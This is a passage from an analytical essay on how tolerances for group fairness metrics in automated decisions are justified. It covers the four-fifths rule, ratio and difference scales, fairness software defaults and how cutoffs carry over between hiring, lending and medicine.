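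The derivation is useful even to people who distrust it, because they can work backwards from a tolerance to the relative weight it implies. For the hiring system, a tolerance of 0.05 is optimal only if a = 0.6b, so anyone who chooses it should be willing to say that the harm of a gap deserves 60% of the weight given to the burden of closing it.

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose a tolerance without such a check. A risk assessment program would minimise its errors, weighted by how much harm each kind does, while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a tolerance τ of each other. They argue correctly that a tolerance guarantees that some solution exists and can make the program more accurate, but both benefits grow as τ gets larger, so neither shows how large τ should be. They use 5% as their example and do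 not derive it. When they introduce the figure, they apply it to predicted rates of reoffending rather than to the false negative rates in their formula.

The formula also needs correcting. The text describes a weighted sum of false negatives and false positives, but the formula counts only false negatives. A program that labelled every defendant high-risk would have no false negatives, so it would satisfy the tolerance even though every defendant would be detained.

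Wu and colleagues raise the best objection themselves, with an example from lending. If a bank already wrongly refuses Black applicants more often than white ones, a tolerance of 5% lets it keep a disadvantage of that size. If the bank instead uses the tolerance to wrongly refuse Black applicants less often, it is practising affirmative action by race, which is legally contentious. A tolerance treats the two cases alike, but their consequences may be very different for a group with a history of exclusion. A cost-benefit calculation can weight them differently.

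### Theories of distributive justice

A theory of distributive justice might supply the weights, because it specifies how benefits and burdens should be spread across a society. Egalitarians want people to have equal shares, sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and supporters of maximin want the worst-off to be as well off as possible.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that group fairness measures how departures from these ideals fall on different groups, not whether the ideals have been met. No real system meets an ideal for every individual. The hiring system misses 10% of the qualified people in each group, so if the ideal is that every qualified applicant gets an interview, the departures are evenly spread and the gap of 0.08 in shortlisting does not count against the system. The gap does count against it if the ideal is that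 everyone has an equal chance of an interview.

This is a good way to choose a base measure, but it helps less with the cutoff. When a system falls short of the ideal, Hertweck and colleagues want an auditor to check whether it approximately fulfils the ideal for individuals and whether the shortfalls are biased against a group. Both checks need a tolerance, the first because "approximately" has to be defined and the second because the shortfalls will never be exactly equal across groups in practice.

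Sufficientarianism does set a threshold, but it applies to how much a person has, not to the gap between people. Hertweck and colleagues borrow an example in which ten people each need five units of food to survive and only forty units are available. If everyone received four units, all ten would die, but unequal shares could save eight. A rule that limited the gap between people would lead to the worst possible outcome.

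Buijsman uses John Rawls's theory of justice, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, among other conditions. This suggests reducing the gap between groups for as long as the worst-off group gains, a rule that doesn't require choosing a tolerance. The rule works best in lending. Buijsman cites research showing that equal approval rates can harm a poorer group, because some of the extra borrowers can't repay and the defaults damage their finances. Suppose a default does a borrower three times as much harm as a repaid loan does good. On average, a loan then helps only people with more than a 75% chance of repaying, so the bank shouldn't lend below that threshold, even if a gap in approval rates remains.

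In hiring, the rule leads to a different result. If the employer has 920 interviews to offer, the worse-off group's rate is highest when each group gets 460, which leaves no gap. Justifying a tolerance would require some further fact, for example that the weaker shortlist would lead to fewer jobs for group B later. Rawls also ranks fair equality of opportunity, which covers access to jobs, above the principle about the least advantaged, so a strict Rawlsian might refuse to trade interviews for other benefits at all.

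### Comparing a system with its rivals

An auditor applying maximin has to compare a system with the alternatives that were possible, because maximin sets no pass mark that can be checked by looking at one system. American disparate impact law requires a similar comparison at its last step, when plaintiffs look for a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well.

Such alternatives often exist because two systems can make the same number of mistakes about different people. In group B, the hiring system misses 40 qualified people and shortlists 60 unqualified ones. Another system that missed 20 and wrongly shortlisted 80 would also make 100 mistakes, but it would shortlist 460 people from the group instead of 420. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws on research suggesting that a program can produce fewer false positives without producing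 more false negatives, and it reports results that agree.

The comparison avoids a cutoff when a rival achieves 0.04 with no drawbacks, because nobody then has to decide whether 0.08 is too much, but few rivals meet that condition.

| System | Shortlisted from B | Rate difference | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 420 | 0.08 | 200 |
| Rival 1 | 424 | 0.076 | 200 |
| Rival 2 | 460 | 0.04 | 200 |
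| Rival 3 | 480 | 0.02 | 210 |

Rival 1 is less discriminatory by four interviews, and Rival 3 is better for group B than any of the others but makes ten more mistakes. Somebody has to decide whether Rival 1's improvement is enough to make the employer switch, and whether Rival 3 still serves the employer as well. Even Rival 2 is open to dispute because it makes a different kind of mistake. An employer who loses more from a wasted interview than from a missed candidate will consider it worse.

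If two systems count as equally accurate whenever the difference between them is within statistical error, the allowed loss of accuracy depends on the amount of data. With 2,000 decisions, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 90% extends about 1.3 points each way, so an alternative could make up to 26 more mistakes and still count as equally accurate. With 200,000 decisions, the allowed loss is only 0.13 points. An employer with more data could therefore reject alternatives that one with less data would have to adopt.

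Upstart, an American company whose software assesses applicants for personal loans, agreed in 2020 with two advocacy groups that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor its model and publish the results. The firm compared approvals by impact ratio and prices by standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread. It considered whether disparities were practically as well as statistically significant, and looked for less discriminatory models. In its final report, in 2024, the firm described an impasse with Upstart over whether a less discriminatory model performed well enough to replace the existing one.

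The monitorship thus needed two cutoffs. The first, a level of practical significance, determines when the search for alternatives begins. If that level were an impact ratio of 0.90, the hiring system's 0.84 would prompt a search, but if it were 0.80, the employer could keep its system without searching. The second, a tolerance for lost accuracy, determines whether an alternative found in the search replaces the system. These cutoffs are still easier to argue about than an abstract tolerance for unfairness, because the parties can see the alternative model and count who gains and who loses.

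### Coins in two rooms

All of this assumes that a gap between groups is bad, or at least a sign of something bad, in proportion to its size. Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that most such gaps are not unfair in themselves.

Suppose everybody receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. We assign people at random to room A or room B and predict how each person's coin will land. The obvious method is to predict heads if the labeled chance is above 0.5. No other method could be more accurate on average, and this one ignores which room a person is in, so it seems fair.

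Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, 10 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
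| All wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

The rooms differ on every measure because the coins in room A are easier to predict. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and this method violates all of them except calibration, the requirement that a score mean the same thing in both groups. He concludes that none of the ten criteria it violates is necessary for fairness.

Hedden argues against requiring exact equality, but the argument works equally well against requiring differences to stay within a tolerance. The false negative rates in the table differ by 0.30, and they could differ by more. Suppose 49 people in room A have coins that always land heads, the other 51 have coins that never do, and all 100 people in room B have coins labelled 0.49. The method makes no mistakes in room A. In room B it predicts tails for everyone, so it misses every person who gets heads, and the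 gap in false negative rates is 1.00. If the method is fair, fairness cannot require the gap to stay within any tolerance below 1.

### Whether people are like coins

The most direct reply is that the example does not resemble real systems. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, "People Are Not Coins" accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system, but says that Hedden's argument does not apply to most of those in use today. The label on a coin gives that coin's own chance, whereas a hiring system estimates an applicant's chances from how similar people did in the past. An applicant can reasonably complain about errors that come from being lumped together with others, which nobody in the coin example can do.

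Hedden anticipates part of this. He admits that the case is unrealistic, that rooms have no history of oppression, and that room membership has no influence on how a coin lands. But he needs only one fair method that violates a criterion to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. He adds that if we took any real prediction, such as one about loan defaults, and assigned the people to rooms at random, the algorithm might violate the criteria but would still be fair to both rooms.

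That logic seems right, but it helps an employer less than it might appear to. The significance test showed that chance would almost never produce the hiring system's gap, so something connected with group membership is probably responsible. The cause may be innocent, but an auditor has reason to investigate it.

Hedden agrees that violating one of these criteria may be prima facie evidence of unfairness, which further facts could explain away. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, develops this idea into a full account and extends it to calibration. He imagines a city that uses an AI system to decide which houses need treatment for lead paint. Because missing a house with lead paint is so much worse than treating a safe one, the system gives every house the maximum score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to a different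 likelihood of lead paint in each group, but nobody has a reasonable complaint.

Fleisher also describes a case from the philosopher Clinton Castro, in which a program identifies defendants at high risk of violence and offers them free anger management counselling. Men have more false positives than women, much as Black defendants did in the COMPAS dispute. But a false positive here leads to an offer of counselling a man doesn't need, whereas in the court system it could contribute to somebody's detention. Consequentialists have long held that the same gap can be serious or harmless, depending on what the prediction leads to.

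### How strong the evidence must be

When an auditor treats a gap as evidence, the cutoff marks how large the gap has to be before an investigation is worthwhile, rather than how much inequality is acceptable. Fleisher advises the auditor to use what is known about the setting to work out what a fair system's results would look like there, and compare them with the actual results. He doesn't give a numerical method, but the auditor can get one from probability theory and the cost-benefit rule for detention.

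Suppose one hiring system in ten is biased, and half of the biased ones produce a gap of 0.08 or more. If only a tenth of the unbiased ones do, the chance that a system with such a gap is biased is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 36%.

If catching a biased system is worth five times the cost of an investigation, the auditor should investigate whenever the chance of bias is above 20%, as it is here. But suppose that, for many employers in this field, the share of applicants who are qualified differs between the two groups, as in the running example, so that 40% of unbiased systems have gaps this large. The chance of bias is then only about 12%, and the auditor should spend the money elsewhere.

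The numbers are invented, but an agency could study most of the quantities they represent, such as how often systems that pass a thorough investigation have gaps of this size. The weak point is the definition of "unbiased". If managers' old prejudices shaped the records of who is qualified, a system that learned from those records could pass the investigation, and its gap would make similar gaps at other employers seem less likely to result from bias.

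## Whether a cutoff justified in one setting holds in another

In the invented figures above, a gap of 0.08 meant a 36% chance of bias in one field and a 12% chance in another. An agency that adopted 0.08 as its cutoff in the first field would waste money by using it in the second. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos find cutoffs hardest to justify when people reuse them in a new setting without consulting anyone there. The rival positions also differ most on these cases.

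An auditor can reuse a cutoff's number but change the scale, the base measure, the groups or the kind of decision. People have made each of these changes while keeping the 20% tolerance from the four-fifths rule.

### From a ratio to a difference

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how the two common scales are related. Write d for the rate difference and r for one minus the impact ratio. Then

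r = d / (the larger rate).

For the hiring system, r is 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16. Since no rate exceeds 1, r is never smaller than d, so a system that keeps r within 0.2 also keeps d within 0.2. But a system can keep d within 0.2 even when r is above 0.2. Suppose a court's program wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as high-risk. Then d is only 0.01, but r is 0.5 because the error is twice as common for Black defendants.

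How far the two scales can disagree depends on the range of the rates. If both rates lie between a and b and differ by d, then r lies between d/b and d/(a + d). With a difference of 0.05 and rates between 0.3 and 0.7, r is between 0.07 and 0.14, so the two scales give similar results. If the rates can range from 0.01 to 0.41, the same difference can give any r from 0.12 to 0.83.

Yeh and colleagues used real data to test a simple classifier, drawing 1.5 million sets of random parameters in each of several settings. They compared Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, and Democrats and Republicans in LIAR, a collection of statements for training lie detectors. Because accuracy stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, the difference d and ratio r between the groups' accuracies lay almost on a straight line. False positive and false negative rates ran from 0 to 1, so the same difference could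 occur with very different ratios. Removing race or party from the inputs, along with features that stood in for them, kept the differences small, but r still ranged from 0 to 1. A limit on the difference may therefore require no further changes from a developer who has already removed those inputs.

Random classifiers show what is possible rather than what developers would build, so Yeh and colleagues also trained models to be fair. When they added a penalty for unfairness to the training objective, the choice of scale (difference or ratio) hardly mattered. The choice did matter when they used a method that aims to guarantee that a model stays within a stated limit. On the COMPAS data, models with a limit on the difference in false negative rates had widely varying ratios, while models with a limit on the ratio stayed close to a line.

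Yeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer ratios unless the application gives them a reason not to. They also asked five teams that had published fairness papers in 2021 and 2022 why they had used differences, and all five said they had followed earlier papers.

That is a poor reason, but strictness isn't a good reason to prefer ratios either, since anyone who wants a stricter limit on differences can choose a smaller number. The better argument for ratios is that doubling someone's risk can matter even when the risk is low, depending on the harm. Among 1,000 people in each group who would not reoffend, rates of 2% and 1% mean ten more wrong labels for Black defendants. That is serious if the label leads to jail, but trivial if it leads to a leaflet. Yeh and colleagues also advise researchers who use differences to report both measures. Publishing the two rates would be better,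 because readers could then calculate any measure they wanted.

The table shows why the numerical value of a tolerance must change when the scale changes. Each entry is the lowest rate that a rule allows for the other group.

| Larger rate | Impact ratio at least 0.80 | Difference at most 0.10 | Difference at most 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 20% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
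| 2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

The last column contains a mistake that people make in practice. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* cites the four-fifths rule as an example of a cutoff of 0.2, but applies it to a difference. Rates of 20% and 2% would then pass, although the impact ratio is 0.10. A system that shortlisted 20% of one group and nobody from the other would pass too. (The paper's experiments use 0.10, so the slip doesn't affect its results.)

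The error can also hide a large gap in real data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports that 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have high incomes in the census data that researchers often use to test fairness methods. A system that reproduced those rates would have a difference of 0.195 and pass a cutoff of 0.2, but its impact ratio would be 0.36.

### From selection rates to error rates

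Fairness software has applied the 80% figure to much more than selection rates. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven fairness products in February 2022 and found that six suggested it: Aequitas, IBM's AIF360, Audit-AI, and products from Salesforce, FairPlay and H2O.ai. The seventh, Microsoft's Fairlearn, suggested no cutoff and accounted for more than half of the downloads they counted.

Leaving a threshold out of a software tool doesn't always keep people from using one. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took 80% from AIF360 instead. The computer scientists who first turned the 80% rule into a formula chose the value for "notational convenience only".

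Fairlearn leaves out the four-fifths cutoff, and its *Common fairness metrics* now also says that people often misapply the rule and that it has "no validity" outside US federal employment law. Aequitas still uses the rule for almost everything. Its *Understanding Output* says that, with the tolerance set at 20%, any disparity measure between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as fair, in line with the rule. In a sample audit, Aequitas applied a threshold of 0.8 to six measures, four of which were error rates. The R package *fairmodels* does much the same by default in its main function, *fairness_check*.

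H2O.ai was more cautious. Watkins and Chen quote a paper on its methods that acknowledges the threshold may not be relevant to measures other than the impact ratio.

That caution is sensible because error rates are usually lower than selection rates and are calculated from fewer people. Suppose the hiring system's true shortlisting rate is 46% in both groups, and its true false positive rate is 10% in both. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the ratio of shortlisting rates would almost never fall below 0.8 by chance. But only 500 applicants from group A and 600 from group B are unqualified, so the ratio of false positive rates would fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in five. The same cutoff is therefore much less reliable for false positive rates than for shortlisting rates.

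A ratio cutoff on error rates can also penalise an improvement. If a developer reduces the false positive rate from 10% to 2% for one group and from 9% to 1% for the other, both groups are better off and the difference is still one percentage point. But the ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.50, so the improved system can fail a cutoff that the original passed.

The choice of base measure alone can decide whether a model passes a fairness check. In an example from KDnuggets' *How to easily check if your Machine Learning model is fair?*, software compares older women with older men and finds ratios of 1.01 for true positive rates, 0.93 for positive rates and 0.77 for false positive rates. Only the false positive ratios fall outside the range of 0.8 to 1.25, for both older and younger women. Because of them, the software reports that the model "cannot be called fair", though it adds that this doesn't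 mean the model is unfair.

### One pair of numbers for everything

Some packages use one range for every ratio and another for every difference. TrustyAI's *Bias metrics* describes a model as reasonably fair if the difference in positive rates is between -0.1 and 0.1, or if their ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. It says a difference within that range can be attributed to other factors such as sample size. This is wrong for the hiring system, because a difference of 0.08 between groups of 1,000 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

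The upper limit of 1.2 is also a problem because it is lower than 1.25, the reciprocal of 0.8, so the result can depend on which group's rate is the denominator. If the employer shortlists 500 people from group A and 410 from group B, B's rate divided by A's is 0.82, which passes, but A's divided by B's is 1.22, which fails.

Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the guide to another package, lists a "fair area" for dozens of measures, without reasons. Most ratios have the range 0.8 to 1.2 and most differences have 0.1 either way, whether the software is classifying people, predicting a quantity or recommending products. Applied to the hiring system, its checks for classifiers include these:

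| Measure | Hiring system | Fair area | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.84 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Passes |
| Rate difference | 0.08 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Passes |
| Rate difference divided by the spread of individual results (Cohen's d) | 0.16 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Fails |
| Rate difference in standard deviations | 3.6 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Fails |
| Difference in true positive rates | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Passes |
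| Difference in false positive rates | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Passes |

The first four rows use the same two rates, and 0.1 means something different in each row where it appears. When rates are near 50%, a limit of 0.1 on Cohen's d allows a rate difference of only about 0.05. In the fourth row, the guide calls the measure the "2SD-Rule", after the convention of two standard deviations, but lists a limit of 0.1. In large samples, about 92% of systems that treat both groups alike would exceed 0.1 standard deviations by chance and fail.

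The limit of 0.1 also applies to the difference between two groups' average predictions. That limit is ten cents if the software predicts salaries in dollars, but $100 if it predicts them in thousands of dollars. Unless someone rescales the predictions first, the verdict can depend on the developer's choice of unit.

### To other groups

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos say that people who apply the 20% threshold to characteristics other than gender have not justified doing so. This is too broad, because the four-fifths rule covers race and ethnic group as well as sex, but it is right about age and disability, which the rule does not cover. Barach, for example, treats 0.80 as the legal cutoff in an audit whose protected characteristics include being forty or over.

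More generally, whether a system passes a cutoff depends partly on how many groups are compared. Fairlearn's developers warn that dividing people into smaller categories makes it more likely that some group will fail. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and every applicant has a 46% chance of being shortlisted. With two groups, the lower rate falls below four-fifths of the higher one about 15% of the time. With eight groups, the lowest rate falls below four-fifths of the highest more than 80% of the time. An auditor who used the same cutoff but switched from comparing men and women to comparing eight combinations of sex and race would usually find a failure even if there were no discrimination.

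The comparison group can change as well. US enforcement agencies compare each group with the one that has the highest rate, while Aequitas compares it with a reference group that the user selects. Watkins and Chen criticise a common version of the formula that always puts the majority group in the denominator. Suppose a third, smaller group is shortlisted at a rate of 60%, and groups A and B at their usual 50% and 42%. With A as the reference group, the ratios are 1.20 and 0.84, both within Aequitas's range. Under the agencies' method, B's ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which fails.

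### To decisions with different stakes

The 80% figure has also moved into lending and medicine. FairPlay's mortgage monitor sorts ratios into three groups: below 80%, between 80% and 90%, and above 90%. Yet Watkins and Chen found no mention of the four-fifths rule in the federal fair lending regulations that they examined. They also cite a Justice Department civil rights manual that warns the rule doesn't suit some disparities even in employment. IBM's *tutorial medical expenditure* covers a model that scores people's use of healthcare. Watkins and Chen quote its advice that one minus the ratio should typically be below 0.2, which means a ratio above 80%.

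Some companies present the figure as law. Fiddler, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, tells users that under the rule the ratio "has to be greater than 80%" and calls it the only legal metric available. Watkins and Chen found a similar description of 0.80 as a legal requirement in Audit-AI.

A hiring cutoff can be too lenient for medicine. Suppose a program detects 90% of cancers in one group and 72% in another. The ratio of these rates is 0.80, so the program passes the four-fifths guideline for hiring. Among 1,000 patients with cancer in each group, it misses 100 in the first and 280 in the second. Few doctors would accept that difference just because a hiring guideline allows it.

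The 0.8 cutoff lacked a good justification even in hiring, where its main support was that public agencies had adopted it. That support doesn't extend to hospitals or banks. The rule is crude even as a way of selecting practices for scrutiny. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* argues that it often picks out practices that don't need further scrutiny and misses others that do.

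Audits from 2026 still tend to borrow their cutoffs. Huang and Hooker did so for car insurance, and Narla did so for models in fields as different as lending and education. Selvaraj and colleagues chose a tolerance for their own field but gave little reason for its size. Different cutoffs would have changed some verdicts on the car insurers and on the software Selvaraj and colleagues tested.

Barach tries to audit individual decisions instead of groups. The method replaces an applicant's protected characteristics, and close stand-ins for them, with those of the advantaged group, then rescores the application with the hiring system. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it for review. On the census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions ranked highest by change in score found 55% of the people the method counted as harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers selected decisions by group membership.

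These results follow partly from Barach's definition of a harmed applicant, which uses the same replacement that produces the ranking. But the method has an advantage in a new setting, because each flag depends on whether that employer's own system would have decided differently, so it needs no tolerance set elsewhere. The auditor still has to decide which details are fair evidence of merit and which stand in for a protected characteristic. A postcode might stand in for one in hiring but be fair evidence in flood insurance. Barach also still relies on a cutoff to judge the outcome, reporting that correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to "legal parity", a term that assumes 0.80 is the legal standard.

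### Choosing the measure that passes

When several cutoffs are in use, a company can look at its results and then pick a cutoff it meets. Suppose it may use either a ratio between two groups' rates of at least 0.8 or a difference of at most 0.1. If the higher rate is M, the first rule allows a difference of 0.2M and the second allows 0.1. The ratio rule is therefore more lenient when M is above 50%, and the difference rule is more lenient below that. With rates of 90% and 75%, the company can report the ratio of 0.83 and leave out the difference of 0.15. With rates of 20% and 11%, it can report the difference of 0.09 and leave out the ratio of 0.55.

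Adding base measures gives the employer in the running example more choice over what to report. It could publish the four passes in the table above and omit the two failures, and every number in its report would be correct. The guide to *fairness_check* suggests that a model which passes all five checks is "even more fair", which encourages auditors to count passes. But several of those checks can share the same inputs, and all five may fail to measure what matters in a particular case.

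A model's verdict can change even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Version 0.2.0 of the *fairmodels* package switched from differences to ratios to follow the four-fifths rule, according to its publisher, ModelOriented. A user who updated the package could have seen the same model, on the same data, go from pass to fail or the reverse.

Watkins and Chen expect a fixed target to make selective reporting worse. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They had no data on how often this happens, so their worry is plausible but unconfirmed.

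Requiring companies to name the measure and cutoff in advance would stop them from choosing after seeing their results, but an employer that knows it rejects most applicants could still name a difference of 0.1 as its cutoff. A regulator could prevent that by choosing the measure itself or by requiring every company to publish its rates and counts.

### What each position expects to carry over

Defenders of statistical tests can use the same significance level in any field, because it means the same rate of false alarms whether a system sorts job applicants or patients. In differential fairness, ε also keeps its meaning across fields. Neither position implies that a gap tolerable in one field is tolerable in another.

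People who favour a conventional cutoff can apply it wherever the body that set it has authority. To apply it elsewhere, they would have to show that it separates cases worth investigating from the rest about as well in the new field as in the old one.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos keep the same logical definition across contexts, but stakeholders in each context supply new truth values and choose the logic again. Their Łukasiewicz version has an awkward result if group membership means how far society sets a group apart. The same group would have roughly the same truth value in a shop and in a courtroom, so the tolerance would be the same for a discount as for detention, unless respondents or an extra condition accounted for the stakes. Someone who derives cutoffs from consequences would expect very different tolerances in those two places, and would also expect two unrelated fields to share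 a cutoff if the harms, costs and starting gap were the same.

A survey could test these expectations about people's judgements by narrowing the gap until respondents stop objecting. The researchers would need to change one thing at a time: the stakes, the group, the base measure, or whether the same rates appear as a difference, a ratio or a count of people. If the gap people tolerated depended mainly on the stakes, they would be reasoning as the consequentialist expects. If it depended mainly on the group, that would favour the reading based on social separation. If it hardly changed, asking people again in every new context would be unnecessary. If it changed whenever the researchers replaced a difference with the equivalent ratio, the answers would be too unstable to set a cutoff in any field.

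Testing how well a cutoff detects discrimination is a separate task that requires records of investigations. An agency could select systems at random in hiring, lending and insurance, investigate each one thoroughly, and record the gap between groups and what the investigators found. The selection has to be random because an agency that investigates only systems with ratios below 0.8 learns nothing about those with higher ratios. Researchers could then find the cutoff that works best in hiring, apply it to lending, and count how many more errors it produces there than a cutoff fitted to lending. A small increase would justify using the same cutoff in both fields to decide which systems to investigate. It would not show how large a gap people should have to accept when investigators find an innocent cause.
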